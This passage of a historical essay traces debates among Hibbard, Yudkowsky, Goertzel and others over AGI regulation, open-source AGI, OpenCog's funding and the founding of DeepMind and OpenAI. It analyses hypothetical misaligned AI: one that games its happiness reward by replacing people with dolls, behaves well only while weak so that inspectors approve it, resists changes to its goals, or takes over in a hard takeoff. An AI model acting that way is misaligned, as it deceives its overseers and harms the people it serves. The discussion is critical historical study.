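The strict version is also in tension with Hibbard's opening argument that governments would give their AIs the values of political and military power, since it would let a government build the only legal one. His safeguard was the public movement, which would have to control the government closely enough to change what it wanted from the AI. The Manhattan Project is not a reassuring model for such control, since most voters did not know it existed.

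### The threshold against a chip from 2026

Hibbard wrote that machine intelligence would most likely first appear in a facility like the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer that filled a large building in Yokohama. The Earth Simulator was then the world's fastest computer. It could perform about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, and his limit was about 25 times that speed.

How one current chip compares depends on what counts as an operation. AI chips can work with short, coarse numbers or with long, precise ones, and they are much faster with the coarse ones that AI training tolerates. Hibbard did not specify a precision. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, gives these preliminary peak speeds for its Rubin chip:

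| Length of each number | Operations per second | Multiple of Hibbard's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.033 |
| 32 bits | 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.13 |
| 16 bits | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 4 |
| 8 bits | 1.75 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 17.5 |
| 4 bits (training) | 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 35 |

A single chip therefore exceeds the limit by a factor of 4 to 35 at the precisions used for AI. In 64-bit arithmetic it falls short by a factor of 30, but still nearly matches the whole Earth Simulator. In the Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, 박 (2026) put shipments at more than 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 chips if each rack holds 72. Hibbard meant his exemptions for rare cases, but his inspectors would now face tens of thousands of new machines every month, each over the limit by itself.

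His limit for individual chips has held up less well. He set it at *N* divided by 1,000 or 10,000, which gives 10<sup>12</sup> or 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second. He thought 10<sup>12</sup> would be plenty for anyone's graphics and sound, and expected the technology for making chips faster to reach its limit at about that speed. A Rubin chip running at 16-bit precision is 4,000 times faster than 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second.

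Hibbard chose *N* as a rough mark of where machines might become much more intelligent than people, but a single Rubin chip is not a superhuman mind. A regulator could raise *N* whenever chips improve, but the limit would then identify the biggest projects rather than mark a level of intelligence. That may still be useful, since the biggest projects are probably the ones most worth inspecting.

Speed is also the wrong quantity to limit. How much a model can learn in training depends on total computing, which is speed multiplied by time. A machine running at nine-tenths of Hibbard's limit for ten months does nine times as much computing as one running at the limit for one month, yet only the second would be illegal.

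His definitions are also dated. A language model learns first by predicting text, and developers usually add reinforcement learning later, so a rule about its "only initial reinforcement value" is hard to apply. The model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so a company's lawyers could argue that it no longer learns. Hibbard considered designs that did not seem to rely on reinforcement, and replied that all intelligence was fundamentally reinforcement learning. That was a reasonable theory, but his law would have depended on its being true.

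Hibbard knew that "wild cards" could upset the plan. His examples included Goertzel's Novamente project reaching human-level intelligence with only 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second, and Saddam Hussein spending large sums on a million PlayStation 2 consoles and a team of geniuses in a remote part of Kazakhstan. Better methods have weakened every fixed limit of this kind because each year they achieve the same ability with less computing, though the change has been more gradual than his examples suggest.

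### The mannequins

Yudkowsky replied about an hour and a half after the draft. He ignored the number and objected to the happiness clause. As Hibbard quotes him, an AI could satisfy the clause with "euphoride", an imaginary drug of pure pleasure, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins".

In this argument, the machine gets its reward whenever its recognition program detects happiness. The program responds to faces, voices and body language because the experts trained it on them. A doll with the right face and voice may score as well as a happy person, and an AI with advanced technology can produce enormous numbers of dolls with less effort than it takes to make one person happy. It would therefore maximise its reward by replacing people with dolls.

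The AI would behave well as long as it lacked the power to do this, or calculated that it would lose the fight. Inspectors in the design team would therefore see a machine that made people happy, and would approve it. The objection concerns one clause, but it also counts against any inspection that relies on watching how a weak AI behaves.

Hibbard replied the next day that Yudkowsky was describing a crude reflex. He argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world, which would connect human happiness with family life, friends, freedom, food and meaningful work. As an example, he said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but he never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recorder. He added that Yudkowsky's objection would count against any definition of values based on what a machine can observe. He said the institute avoided the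 objection only by leaving its terms undefined, which gave a loophole to anyone who wanted to evade its guidelines.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were still arguing in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He had by then replaced the dolls in the example with tiny molecular smiley faces that filled the galaxy. Hibbard objected that no superintelligence would be fooled by something any person can see through. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the assumptions contradictory because they made the AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face.

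Yudkowsky replied that programmers don't hand the AI its code to check against what they meant: "The AI *is* the code." He argued that nobody can show the AI a molecular smiley face during training and mark it as wrong, because nobody can make one yet. By the time the AI can make them, the few frowns of people who disapprove will be outweighed by a vast number of smiles.

Hibbard's example of his wife supports Yudkowsky's argument. Hibbard would refuse the doll because he already cares about his wife, and the sound of her voice matters to him as a sign of how she is. A machine rewarded for the sound alone may understand the difference perfectly and still have no reason to act on it. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, raised this with Hibbard a few days later. Powell said he would not permanently switch on people's pleasure centres because he cared about what they said they wanted,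 while Hibbard's AI cared only about what made them happy. Hibbard answered that the AI would take into account what people say, and the whole way they live, because these are part of how they express happiness.

By then Hibbard had also revised the design. The AI would keep relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, and the people it currently recognised would confirm its judgements. This would help if human expressions changed over time. But if the AI ever counted dolls as people, dolls would be among those confirming its judgements. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions.

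Six years later Hibbard gave up the idea for a related reason. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admitted that an AI rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He still denied that it would make smiley faces, and called that argument moot. The distinction is fair, but both failures would happen because the AI finds it easier to change what it measures than to do what its designers hoped for.

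The rest of the 2003 plan doesn't depend on the happiness clause. A government could still require licences, place inspectors in design teams and control the supply of chips. But the inspectors would then have no agreed standard to apply, and neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky had one to offer.

### Whether to trust Congress

In the same message, Yudkowsky drew a political conclusion from the mannequins. He wrote that democracy has no divine right and confers only the illusion of infallibility, and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He thought Hibbard had just demonstrated the problem by proposing a fatal rule in good faith. He added that if he were given to passing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture, which was in a way an answer to his own challenge. Hibbard replied that such a ban would ensure safety by eliminating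 intelligence.

Others on the list trusted voters less. A week earlier, Samantha Atkins had written that most Americans believed in demons, couldn't find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra, so the public did not deserve Hibbard's faith in it.

Hibbard thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty and said everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. On his web page, he compared the institute's supporters to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s, who claimed to act for humanity but despised ordinary people.

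Yudkowsky and Atkins asked whether the public knows enough to make good rules, while Hibbard cared more about whose interests the rules would serve and whether people had agreed to them. A person who can't find Iraq on a map can still object to a stranger risking her life. In his draft, Hibbard argued that anyone who respects people enough to want a safe singularity for them should also ask for their consent.

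Consent does not make a rule safe, however, and on this point the history supports Yudkowsky. If Congress had passed Hibbard's draft in 2003, American law would have required a design that Hibbard himself rejected in 2012. Congress could have repealed the law then, and nine years would have been soon enough because nobody had built anything close to the systems it was meant to limit. In a hard takeoff, there might have been no chance to correct the mistake. So even this disagreement depends a good deal on Goertzel's question about speed.

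### Hibbard's later arguments

In his 2005 essay on ethics and politics, Hibbard credits Goertzel with raising that question. He conceded that if the interval between the first intelligent machines and the singularity is very short, whoever controls the machines may control the world before the public has formed a policy. He hoped for a delay, arguing that complicated technologies run into unforeseen problems and that a superintelligence would need long experience of the human world, which would be hard to conceal.

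Hibbard's essay also proposes a more modest use of public money. He wanted governments to combine regulation with support for research and development, so that projects that obeyed the rules could outcompete those that didn't. This addresses the worry that safety rules put only honest developers at a disadvantage, and it doesn't require the state to own anything. He also proposed treaties to spread both the regulation and the benefits around the world, and a ban on intelligent weapons like the bans on chemical and biological weapons. He warned that intelligent weapons might let a small group rule without needing citizens to serve as soldiers.

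In December he turned to Collective Volition, Yudkowsky's newer proposal. An AI would predict what humanity would jointly want, and act on the prediction only if it was clear enough. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) argued that if it was not, the AI would decide not to create superintelligent minds, but nothing would stop other people from creating them by other methods. He also doubted that a small charity could beat Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. If it did, he expected the American government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison for continuing or publishing their work.

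Hibbard's evidence was the case of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied to patent an encryption device in 1977. According to Hibbard, the government suppressed the work because it threatened American code-breaking. The case shows that officials may act quickly against a researcher when they believe national security is at stake. It is weaker evidence that they could keep control of AI because, as Hibbard noted, other researchers then published a great deal of cryptography research and the government more or less gave up.

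In May 2006, Hibbard complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that none of the speakers at an upcoming conference was likely to argue for regulation. He suggested inviting James Hughes, who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Hughes agreed that regulation had received too little attention. He argued that moderate rules could head off demands for a complete ban, which might have appealed to opponents of regulation.

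That afternoon Hibbard sent the organisers *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006). He asked whether the institute intended to build AI first and have it take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how anyone would enforce its design without government. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter implies an answer closer to the first possibility. A Friendly AI that came first could prevent hostile ones from appearing, so the AI would do the enforcing. Hibbard thought that scenario very unlikely, and a developer who agrees with him has no obvious way to avoid the second question.

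In an interview with Muehlhauser (2015), *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard still held the view he had held since 2001, that the largest risks from AI were political rather than technical. He thought it would be absurd to require a licence for explosives but leave the development of superhuman AI unregulated. But he had become more worried about how the rules would be written. The American banking law of 1933 was 37 pages long and its 2010 successor was 848, partly because lawyers for the affected companies had helped to draft it. AI companies would have just as many lawyers, with AI systems to assist them. The best defence he could offer was an educated public, and he wanted developers to make their designs and test results public, an idea he had taken further in his 2008 paper *Open Source AI*.

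## OpenCog and Ben Goertzel's case for building AGI in the open

In his paper, Hibbard welcomed OpenCog, an open-source project that was already trying this. Goertzel's company Novamente created OpenCog in 2008 from some of its own software. Novamente and the Singularity Institute both provided initial funding.

The institute was a surprising partner because Yudkowsky had written in January 2005 that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die", and that if he believed otherwise he would be working for Goertzel. Three years later his institute was helping to give Novamente's code away. When people asked him about this, he said that he and Goertzel each thought the other mostly harmless. Yudkowsky thought this of Goertzel only because he did not expect him to succeed.

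The institute made Goertzel its director of research, but he recalls in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) that OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The relationship faded after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the institute's leader. The institute decided that OpenCog no longer fitted its focus, and Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt reported that the institute now preferred closed approaches to AGI.

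### What OpenCog was, and who paid for it

OpenCog combined several AI methods around a shared store of knowledge called the AtomSpace, a web of concepts with weighted links between them. One component reasoned about the links using probability, and another wrote small programs and tested them. The designers gave the system explicit goals and expected it to work out smaller goals itself. Goertzel planned to teach the finished system much as parents teach a child. OpenCog stored some of its knowledge as logical statements, so an outsider could in principle read some of what a running system had learned as well as its code.

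Hong Kong's government was an important funder in the early 2010s. Its Innovation and Technology Fund would pay 90 per cent of a project's cost if a private sponsor paid the rest. *OpenCog Hong Kong Project*, a report on one such collaboration with Hong Kong Polytechnic University, describes a plan to build a simple AGI in a video-game world and release it as an open-source toolkit. Novamente, the private sponsor, paid about US$40,000, which implies a total budget of about US$400,000. Another grant, for 2013 and 2014, paid six programmers to work on toy robots that could learn, talk and bond with their owners, according to LittleSis, an online database of connections between influential people and organisations.

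Some of the private share came from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Connor Mycroft's *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong*, an investigation for the South China Morning Post, found that Epstein provided at least US$113,000 for OpenCog between 2010 and 2015, which helped secure at least HK$8.9 million (about US$1.1 million) in government grants. Mycroft found no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel puts Epstein's total support for his work since 2001 at about $360,000 and says he regrets taking it. He writes that about $100,000 of this came after Epstein's 2008 sentencing, but the payments he lists for those years total about $260,000.

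The Hong Kong grants provided public funding with little sign of public control. Goertzel was the lead corporate sponsor of the toy-robot project and directly helped steer the research. Officials could refuse an application, but a sponsor who contributed a tenth of the budget apparently had considerable say over how researchers spent the rest.

Goertzel had many other backers. In an interview for the Vashon Beachcomber's *After Epstein* (2026), he estimated that his AI projects had received "many tens of millions of dollars", perhaps as much as $50 million, over 17 years. One later backer was SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services that he founded in 2017 and that raised money by selling its own cryptocurrency tokens. It has since begun funding other people's research. IT Brief UK reports that SingularityNET offered $1.25 million in grants across 14 areas to speed up work on AGI using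 Hyperon, OpenCog's successor.

OpenCog's results were modest. It controlled a virtual dog that learned tricks by imitation and reward, but the dog never went on sale because the market for virtual worlds had shrunk, according to an announcement reproduced by LittleSis. Hanson Robotics used OpenCog in trials of its humanoid robot Sophia as a meditation assistant. In early 2012, Goertzel estimated that programmers had implemented perhaps half the design. He was also spending much of his time on narrow AI projects to pay his mortgage and put his children through college.

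None of this came close to AGI, and private companies with far more computing power now lead the field. OpenCog's history is weak evidence about the danger of publishing a working AGI, because people have little reason to steal systems like its virtual dog.

### The Scary Idea

In 2010 Goertzel wrote a blog post about his AGI work, and readers influenced by the institute filled the comments with warnings that he would kill everyone if he succeeded. One commenter wrote that going ahead without complete certainty of safety amounted to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel responded that October with an essay on what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who develops advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity but saw no good reason to think it likely.

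Goertzel could not find a clear argument for the claim in print, so he put one together from things he had heard and read:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly drift towards values that leave no place for people.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
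4. A hard takeoff from anything other than a provably Friendly design will probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the statement about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He gave a better answer when arguing with the institute's staff: nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals, raise it with care and make it part of society. Such an AGI would not be a random mind, but a designer can aim at a friendly mind and still miss, as Hibbard did with his happiness clause.

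Goertzel doubted that human values were fragile, because they had changed a great deal over history and already took many forms. However, all of those forms are found in people, who have similar bodies and brains. In a later paper, he and Pitt trace human empathy partly to infants' physical contact with their parents, and warn that a human-like mind in a robot or a chat program would lack this basis for empathy. This makes it harder to infer that values robust in people would be robust in a machine.

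He thought a hard takeoff was possible but had no confident estimate of the odds. He expected gradual progress up to the level of a highly intelligent person, and thought a takeoff very unlikely before an AGI had obviously reached that level, so people would have some warning. He had no strong view on whether a takeoff from an apparently friendly AGI would go badly. He thought that depended on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early versions.

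These answers are stronger against the claim that disaster is "highly likely" than against the case for caution. The claims about random minds and fragile values support the last claim, so the argument has two steps, that a hard takeoff happens and that it goes badly. Goertzel gave no number for either, but if each had a one-in-five chance, the chance of disaster would be 4 per cent. That is far from near certainty, but it would be an extraordinary risk for a small group of programmers to take on everyone's behalf.

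Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would depend on current physics, which scientists might revise, and on a mathematical definition of safety, which nobody had. A proof also could not rule out strange possibilities, such as aliens waiting to eat us once humanity reaches an IQ of 333. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals as it improved itself, but running it would take far too much computing power.

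### Build, study, then decide

Goertzel proposed instead to begin with limited AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters, robot servants and assistants for scientists. Researchers would study how these systems thought and how ethically they behaved, and use the results to develop a theory of both. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing development, or creating an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race.

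Goertzel was right that experiments would teach people things about AGI that theory alone could not. The last step of his plan is weak because he did not say how humanity would decide or who would enforce the decision. In the same essay he wrote that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress, whatever he or anyone else did. If so, a pause was not really an option. A small team could carry out the first part of his plan, but the last part needed the sort of political institution that Hibbard wanted and Goertzel thought unlikely to work.

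Goertzel and Pitt gave another reason to start soon. Computers and programming tools keep improving, so a team using the same AGI ideas will make faster progress in ten years than it can today. Starting while the tools are poor would give ethical theory more time to keep up. Yudkowsky had also concluded in 2001 that waiting was dangerous, but he wanted the most capable team to use the time, while Goertzel wanted to share the work with everybody.

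### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

Michael Anissimov, who had worked for the institute for years, told Goertzel after the 2010 essay that he would write a rigorous argument for the Scary Idea. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (March 2012), Goertzel complained to Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, that he was still waiting for it. He asked the institute to give up the Scary Idea, defend it rigorously or admit that it was an intuition. He said he would stop his AGI work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

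Muehlhauser acknowledged that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He said he was as frustrated by this as Goertzel was, and that he planned to write up arguments for whatever he still believed after working through them.

Goertzel's own position was no more rigorous. He and Muehlhauser discussed a superintelligence whose only goal was to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel thought such a system was probably impossible, because a highly intelligent mind that interacted freely with the world would drift away from such a stupid goal, but he conceded that he could not prove this. Muehlhauser answered that the goal was stupid only by human standards and that the machine would be unlikely to change it.

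Muehlhauser relied on Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who had argued that advanced AIs will tend to protect their goals and improve themselves. Goertzel replied that this held only for a population of AIs competing for resources. But Yudkowsky's car-painting AI from 2001 has no competitors and still resists a change of goal. Goertzel's stronger objection was that real minds might not be so strictly governed by goals. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so a practical AGI might do much of its thinking in other ways, and its goals might change as it did so. That may be true, but it is not obviously reassuring, because an AGI could just as well drift away from a good goal.

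### The case for open code

Goertzel and Pitt presented their preference for open development as an intuition and did not claim to prove that it was safer. They distrusted any elite group that appointed itself to decide what was best for everyone, even if its members were "genuine saints". They thought an open project could draw on the intelligence of people all over the world, and that a closed one would rarely get the same quality of criticism. They cited Linus's law, a saying about open-source software that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Outsiders who could see the design could also look for specific flaws in it instead of only discussing safety in general.

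This is a reason to let outsiders look at the code, but it does not guarantee that enough of them will. AGI code is hard to understand, and a project with a handful of paid programmers may attract few qualified critics. Linus's law also works best for faults that people notice when the program crashes or gives a wrong answer. Readers of the code would have no such clue to a flaw that causes trouble only once an AGI is powerful.

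Secrecy has its own dangers. Someone might take over a closed project's leadership, a government or gang might seize it by force, or a member might leave with its secrets because of money, ambition or a quarrel. A closed group that expects to keep control of AGI therefore has to trust every member as well as its own good intentions. The same argument applies to Hibbard's government project, which would also have held valuable secrets.

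Goertzel and Pitt responded to the danger of malicious copies by pointing out that terrorist groups rarely use the information that is already public about many dangerous technologies. They suggested that people who join such groups are seldom able to turn advanced public research into working machines. They admitted that nobody could say how far this protection extended.

It probably applies less to finished software. Someone who reads about a weapon still has to get the materials and build it, while someone who downloads a working AGI already has the hardest part. The person who copies it might also be in a hurry rather than malicious. Goertzel and Pitt themselves imagined two teams using separate copies of the same code, one working on a cautious AGI and the other rushing to launch one that would rapidly improve itself.

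### Before and after an "AGI Sputnik"

Goertzel and Pitt did not expect governments to prevent any of this. They divided the future into the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik," an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that useful, human-level AGI was coming fairly soon. The name refers to the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957.

Before that moment, they argued, a government would have no clear target. Early AGI research would overlap with narrow AI that people already valued, and experts could not agree on a test to separate them. They could not imagine the US government forcing people to give up Google for the search engines of 1997, or inspectors stopping a hedge fund's programmer from slipping a better learning algorithm into its trading software. If officials limited the intelligence of video-game characters, hackers would release illegal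 versions with smarter ones. They also argued that any country that slowed its research would encourage others to speed up.

Goertzel and Pitt thought that after the Sputnik moment, AGI's benefits would be too obvious for every country to give it up. Some countries might ban AGI, but others would press ahead while diplomats negotiated. Goertzel and Pitt also thought a secret AGI project would be much harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test. A failed ban could be worse than none, because cooperative countries would stop and "rogue nations" might build the first AGI with less concern for ethics. The one exception they allowed was that if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment, governments might have time to agree on treaties like those for nuclear weapons.

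Almost all of this is an argument against a ban, and it is much weaker against licences, inspections or a duty to report accidents. Governments can regulate a technology without wanting to stop it, as they do with cars and medicines. Not every rule needs a definition of AGI, either. An inspector could have applied the speed limit in Hibbard's 2003 draft without deciding whether a machine was generally intelligent.

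Goertzel and Pitt were right to expect governments to be reluctant to give up a profitable technology. So far, they have been less right that AGI development would be hard to detect. The strongest models of the 2020s have needed enormous clusters of specialised chips, which are easier to find than a few programmers with ordinary computers. Better algorithms could still prove them right by reducing the computing power AGI needs until a project is small enough to hide.

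### Hibbard's open source with regulation

Hibbard thought openness and government control were compatible. In *Open Source AI*, he compared the designers of a superhuman AI and the people who finance them with politicians and company directors, because they all make decisions on behalf of others and may be tempted to serve themselves. He wanted the law to recognise AI designers and managers as agents of humanity and require them to reveal their work, including the AI's design. This would make openness a duty to the public, whereas Goertzel valued it mainly as a way to do better and safer research.

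Hibbard agreed with Goertzel that nobody could guarantee an AI would stay friendly, and concluded that as many intelligent people as possible should examine the design. He added that publication would be useful even if a proof of safety were possible, because mathematicians often make mistakes in proofs and other mathematicians find them. Outsiders could also check whether the AI met the conditions the proof assumed, which they could not do if the company published only the proof.

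Goertzel rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, whose details governments have arguably done well to keep secret. A ruling group has reason not to use nuclear weapons, because they would destroy its legitimacy and the economy it depends on. If the same group used a superintelligent AI selfishly, production would continue and the group's power would grow. Secrecy about AI therefore removes a check on the people who control it. This is a strong argument against letting a small group keep AGI to itself, but it does not show that everyone should have a copy.

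Hibbard expected competent and well-meaning people to build AGI first, and their AIs to then stop harmful ones. He thought democratic governments would win this race even with a public design, because they controlled more technological resources than anyone else and would probably have time to respond. But a published design gives every competitor the same starting point, so a government would have to stay ahead through its computers and staff. Hibbard's earlier plan to control powerful chips would have helped, since a government could then publish a design and still restrict who could run it, but he did not make that connection in 2008.

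He also drew on his experience with Vis5D, which he released in 1989 and describes as the first open-source system for displaying data in three dimensions. None of his fears about releasing it came true, and its users were generous and helpful. He called this evidence anecdotal, and the comparison to AGI is not very close, because a hostile user could do little harm with Vis5D.

### The AI Nanny and the reply to Bostrom

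Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the risks of advanced AI to a much larger audience. In a long review also titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) argued that nearly all the book's main ideas had appeared earlier in Yudkowsky's writing. He also found the Scary Idea in the book, in more careful language. Goertzel thought Bostrom had shown that terrible outcomes were possible and then written as if we should expect them.

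Goertzel's main political objection was to "Friendly AI vanguardism", his term for the belief that only a small, exceptionally rational group can be trusted to build a safe superintelligence. Bostrom had suggested that an international project might need to isolate its scientists and let them communicate with the world through a single vetted channel. All of humanity could sponsor it, perhaps through the United Nations General Assembly, even if only one scientist did the work. Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer whom Goertzel quotes, called this "the highway to tyranny" and predicted that whoever had guns and money would control the chosen few.

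Bostrom's arrangement would give many people a say in the project's aims, but hardly anyone would see the work. OpenCog let anyone see its work but gave outsiders no power to stop it. Tsegaye's criticism is hard to answer if the sponsors have no independent way to check what the scientists tell them. Letting inspectors into the laboratory without publishing its designs would partly solve this, but Goertzel did not consider that option. He doubted that governments could regulate AGI at all, because it needs no special materials and has obvious commercial uses.

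By then Goertzel could see that Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM were driving progress, ahead of both kinds of project. He described OpenCog as a maverick attempt to move AGI development away from large companies and towards volunteers, universities and start-ups. He conceded that a dictator or a group like ISIS might copy open code, but thought they would make slower progress than the worldwide community of developers. He wrote that he could not prove openness would work out better, and that nobody could prove the opposite.

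Yet Goertzel also defended a proposal for far stricter control than any government had attempted. The AGI Nanny, or AI Nanny, would be a machine of at least human intelligence with wide powers to watch and police the world. It would not seek to reproduce or radically change itself. It would let most science continue but forcibly prevent anyone from building a more advanced AGI too early or developing other dangerous technologies, such as molecular nanotechnology. Once people understood AGI and its ethics well enough, the Nanny would give up its power.

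Goertzel admitted that this would be a kind of "police state", but thought compassion and an end to material scarcity would make it very different from past ones. Muehlhauser doubted that the Nanny would stay as its makers built it. In a paper with Anna Salamon, he had suggested that building one would probably require a way to keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrote itself, which was the institute's central unsolved problem. Goertzel answered that a Nanny could be much more intelligent than people without being designed for radical self-modification. Even then, its builders would have to get its goals right before giving it control of the world, and trust it to step down.

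Goertzel and Pitt also asked how the Nanny could come to power ethically, but offered no answer. If they built it in the open, a rival team could copy the code and leave out the restraint. The Nanny would then have to be running before the rival's version and stop everyone else, including other people working on OpenCog.

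## How the argument reached DeepMind and OpenAI

Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's, did more than OpenCog to bring AGI into industry. Legg, who had proposed the name AGI, worked at Goertzel's company Webmind and later studied theoretical models of superintelligent machines with Marcus Hutter in Switzerland. He finished his thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", in 2008, according to the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*. In it he formally defined intelligence as the reward an agent can expect to earn across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. According to TEDAI's *Shane Legg*, a speaker's biography, this work won him the research prize of the Canadian Singularity Institute, a sister organisation of Yudkowsky's. Legg had worked for Goertzel and won this prize before he had his own company.

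He met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed video games, at University College London in 2009. The next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI.

### The money behind DeepMind

Few investors in 2010 would have taken that aim seriously. *Book Review*, a post on the blog Millicosm, retells the account in *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. The founders went to America to look for seed money, and Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute ran. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, and Thiel backed the company. In LittleSis's shorter account, Hassabis met Thiel at the conference, which Thiel was also funding.

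Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree that DeepMind found its first important investor through the institute's conference. Yudkowsky's contribution was an introduction. DeepMind went on to train neural networks with reinforcement learning, which combined the opaque methods he had complained about in 2008 with the reward-driven design he had criticized in Hibbard's plan.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested. In May 2011 he discussed the institute with Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell. They published the call and the emails that followed it in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and said the institute was the first group to alert him to the problem. He wrote that when developers of narrow AI knew about the problem at all, their awareness could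 often be traced to the institute. He also repeated advice to AI developers from Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Looks had earlier written OpenCog's program-learning component.

Tallinn had a smaller part in DeepMind than people later claimed. Commenting on a post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that he had stayed out of the first funding round and that his fund had joined the next two, ending up with about 1 per cent of the company. Investing in AGI despite his fears was consistent with what he had told Karnofsky, that the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, commercial or not. The investment applied Yudkowsky's "selective support" to a company. Because a holder of 1 per cent can ask questions but can't outvote anyone, this kind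 of support depends on the investor's judgement of the founders.

Some of the people who brought the debate to the laboratories had doubts about the institute. Dario Amodei, then a young scientist, was on the 2011 call and said the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would most likely not apply to what happened. Karnofsky thought that better tools would make the institute's research obsolete before anyone built AGI. Amodei later worked at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, where Tallinn led the first investment round. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, when the foundation he then led gave it $30 million. These many personal links are poor evidence that anyone in a laboratory accepted Yudkowsky's theory.

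### DeepMind's safety board

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders wanted an ethics and safety board to oversee the use of their technology. A second *Book review* of Mallaby's history, on LessWrong, says that Suleyman pressed Google hardest for it. The board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman took part. Hassabis was angry afterwards because he believed the two men had used the meeting to help start a competitor, OpenAI.

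That seems to have been the board's only meeting, and Google never published a list of its members. DeepMind's leaders then negotiated for years to get a legal structure that would limit Google's control, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting one.

Yudkowsky had predicted in 2001 that a review board would do harm by forcing bad theories on good researchers. This board failed well before that point because it had no power to force anyone to do anything. Its members also had interests of their own, since somebody who knows enough to review an AGI laboratory, and is rich or prominent enough for Google to listen to, may well be able to found another one.

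### What OpenAI promised in 2015

In April 2026, Musk testified to a jury that Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to machines. Fortune (2026) reported that he traced OpenAI's origin to this insult. He gave a similar account in an earlier interview, calling himself the prime mover behind OpenAI and saying he had wanted an open-source nonprofit as a counterweight to Google (Fortune, 2023).

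The quarrel may well explain why Musk paid, but Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote the proposal. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and staff would earn what they might at a start-up. He added that the project would support all regulation. Hibbard had also wanted a Manhattan Project, but a government one, whereas Altman assumed the money would be private.

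In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". He was teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted AGI development stopped, so he may have overstated Yudkowsky's influence. In his 2015 emails, Altman gave fear of Google as the motive for starting OpenAI.

OpenAI announced its founding as a nonprofit research company on 11 December 2015. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, promising that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Musk's reason was that having many AIs was probably better than having a few, especially if each was an extension of some individual's will. When Levy asked whether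 this would empower a "Dr. Evil", Altman answered that most people are good and that their many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. He said that if a single AI were vastly more powerful than anything else, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

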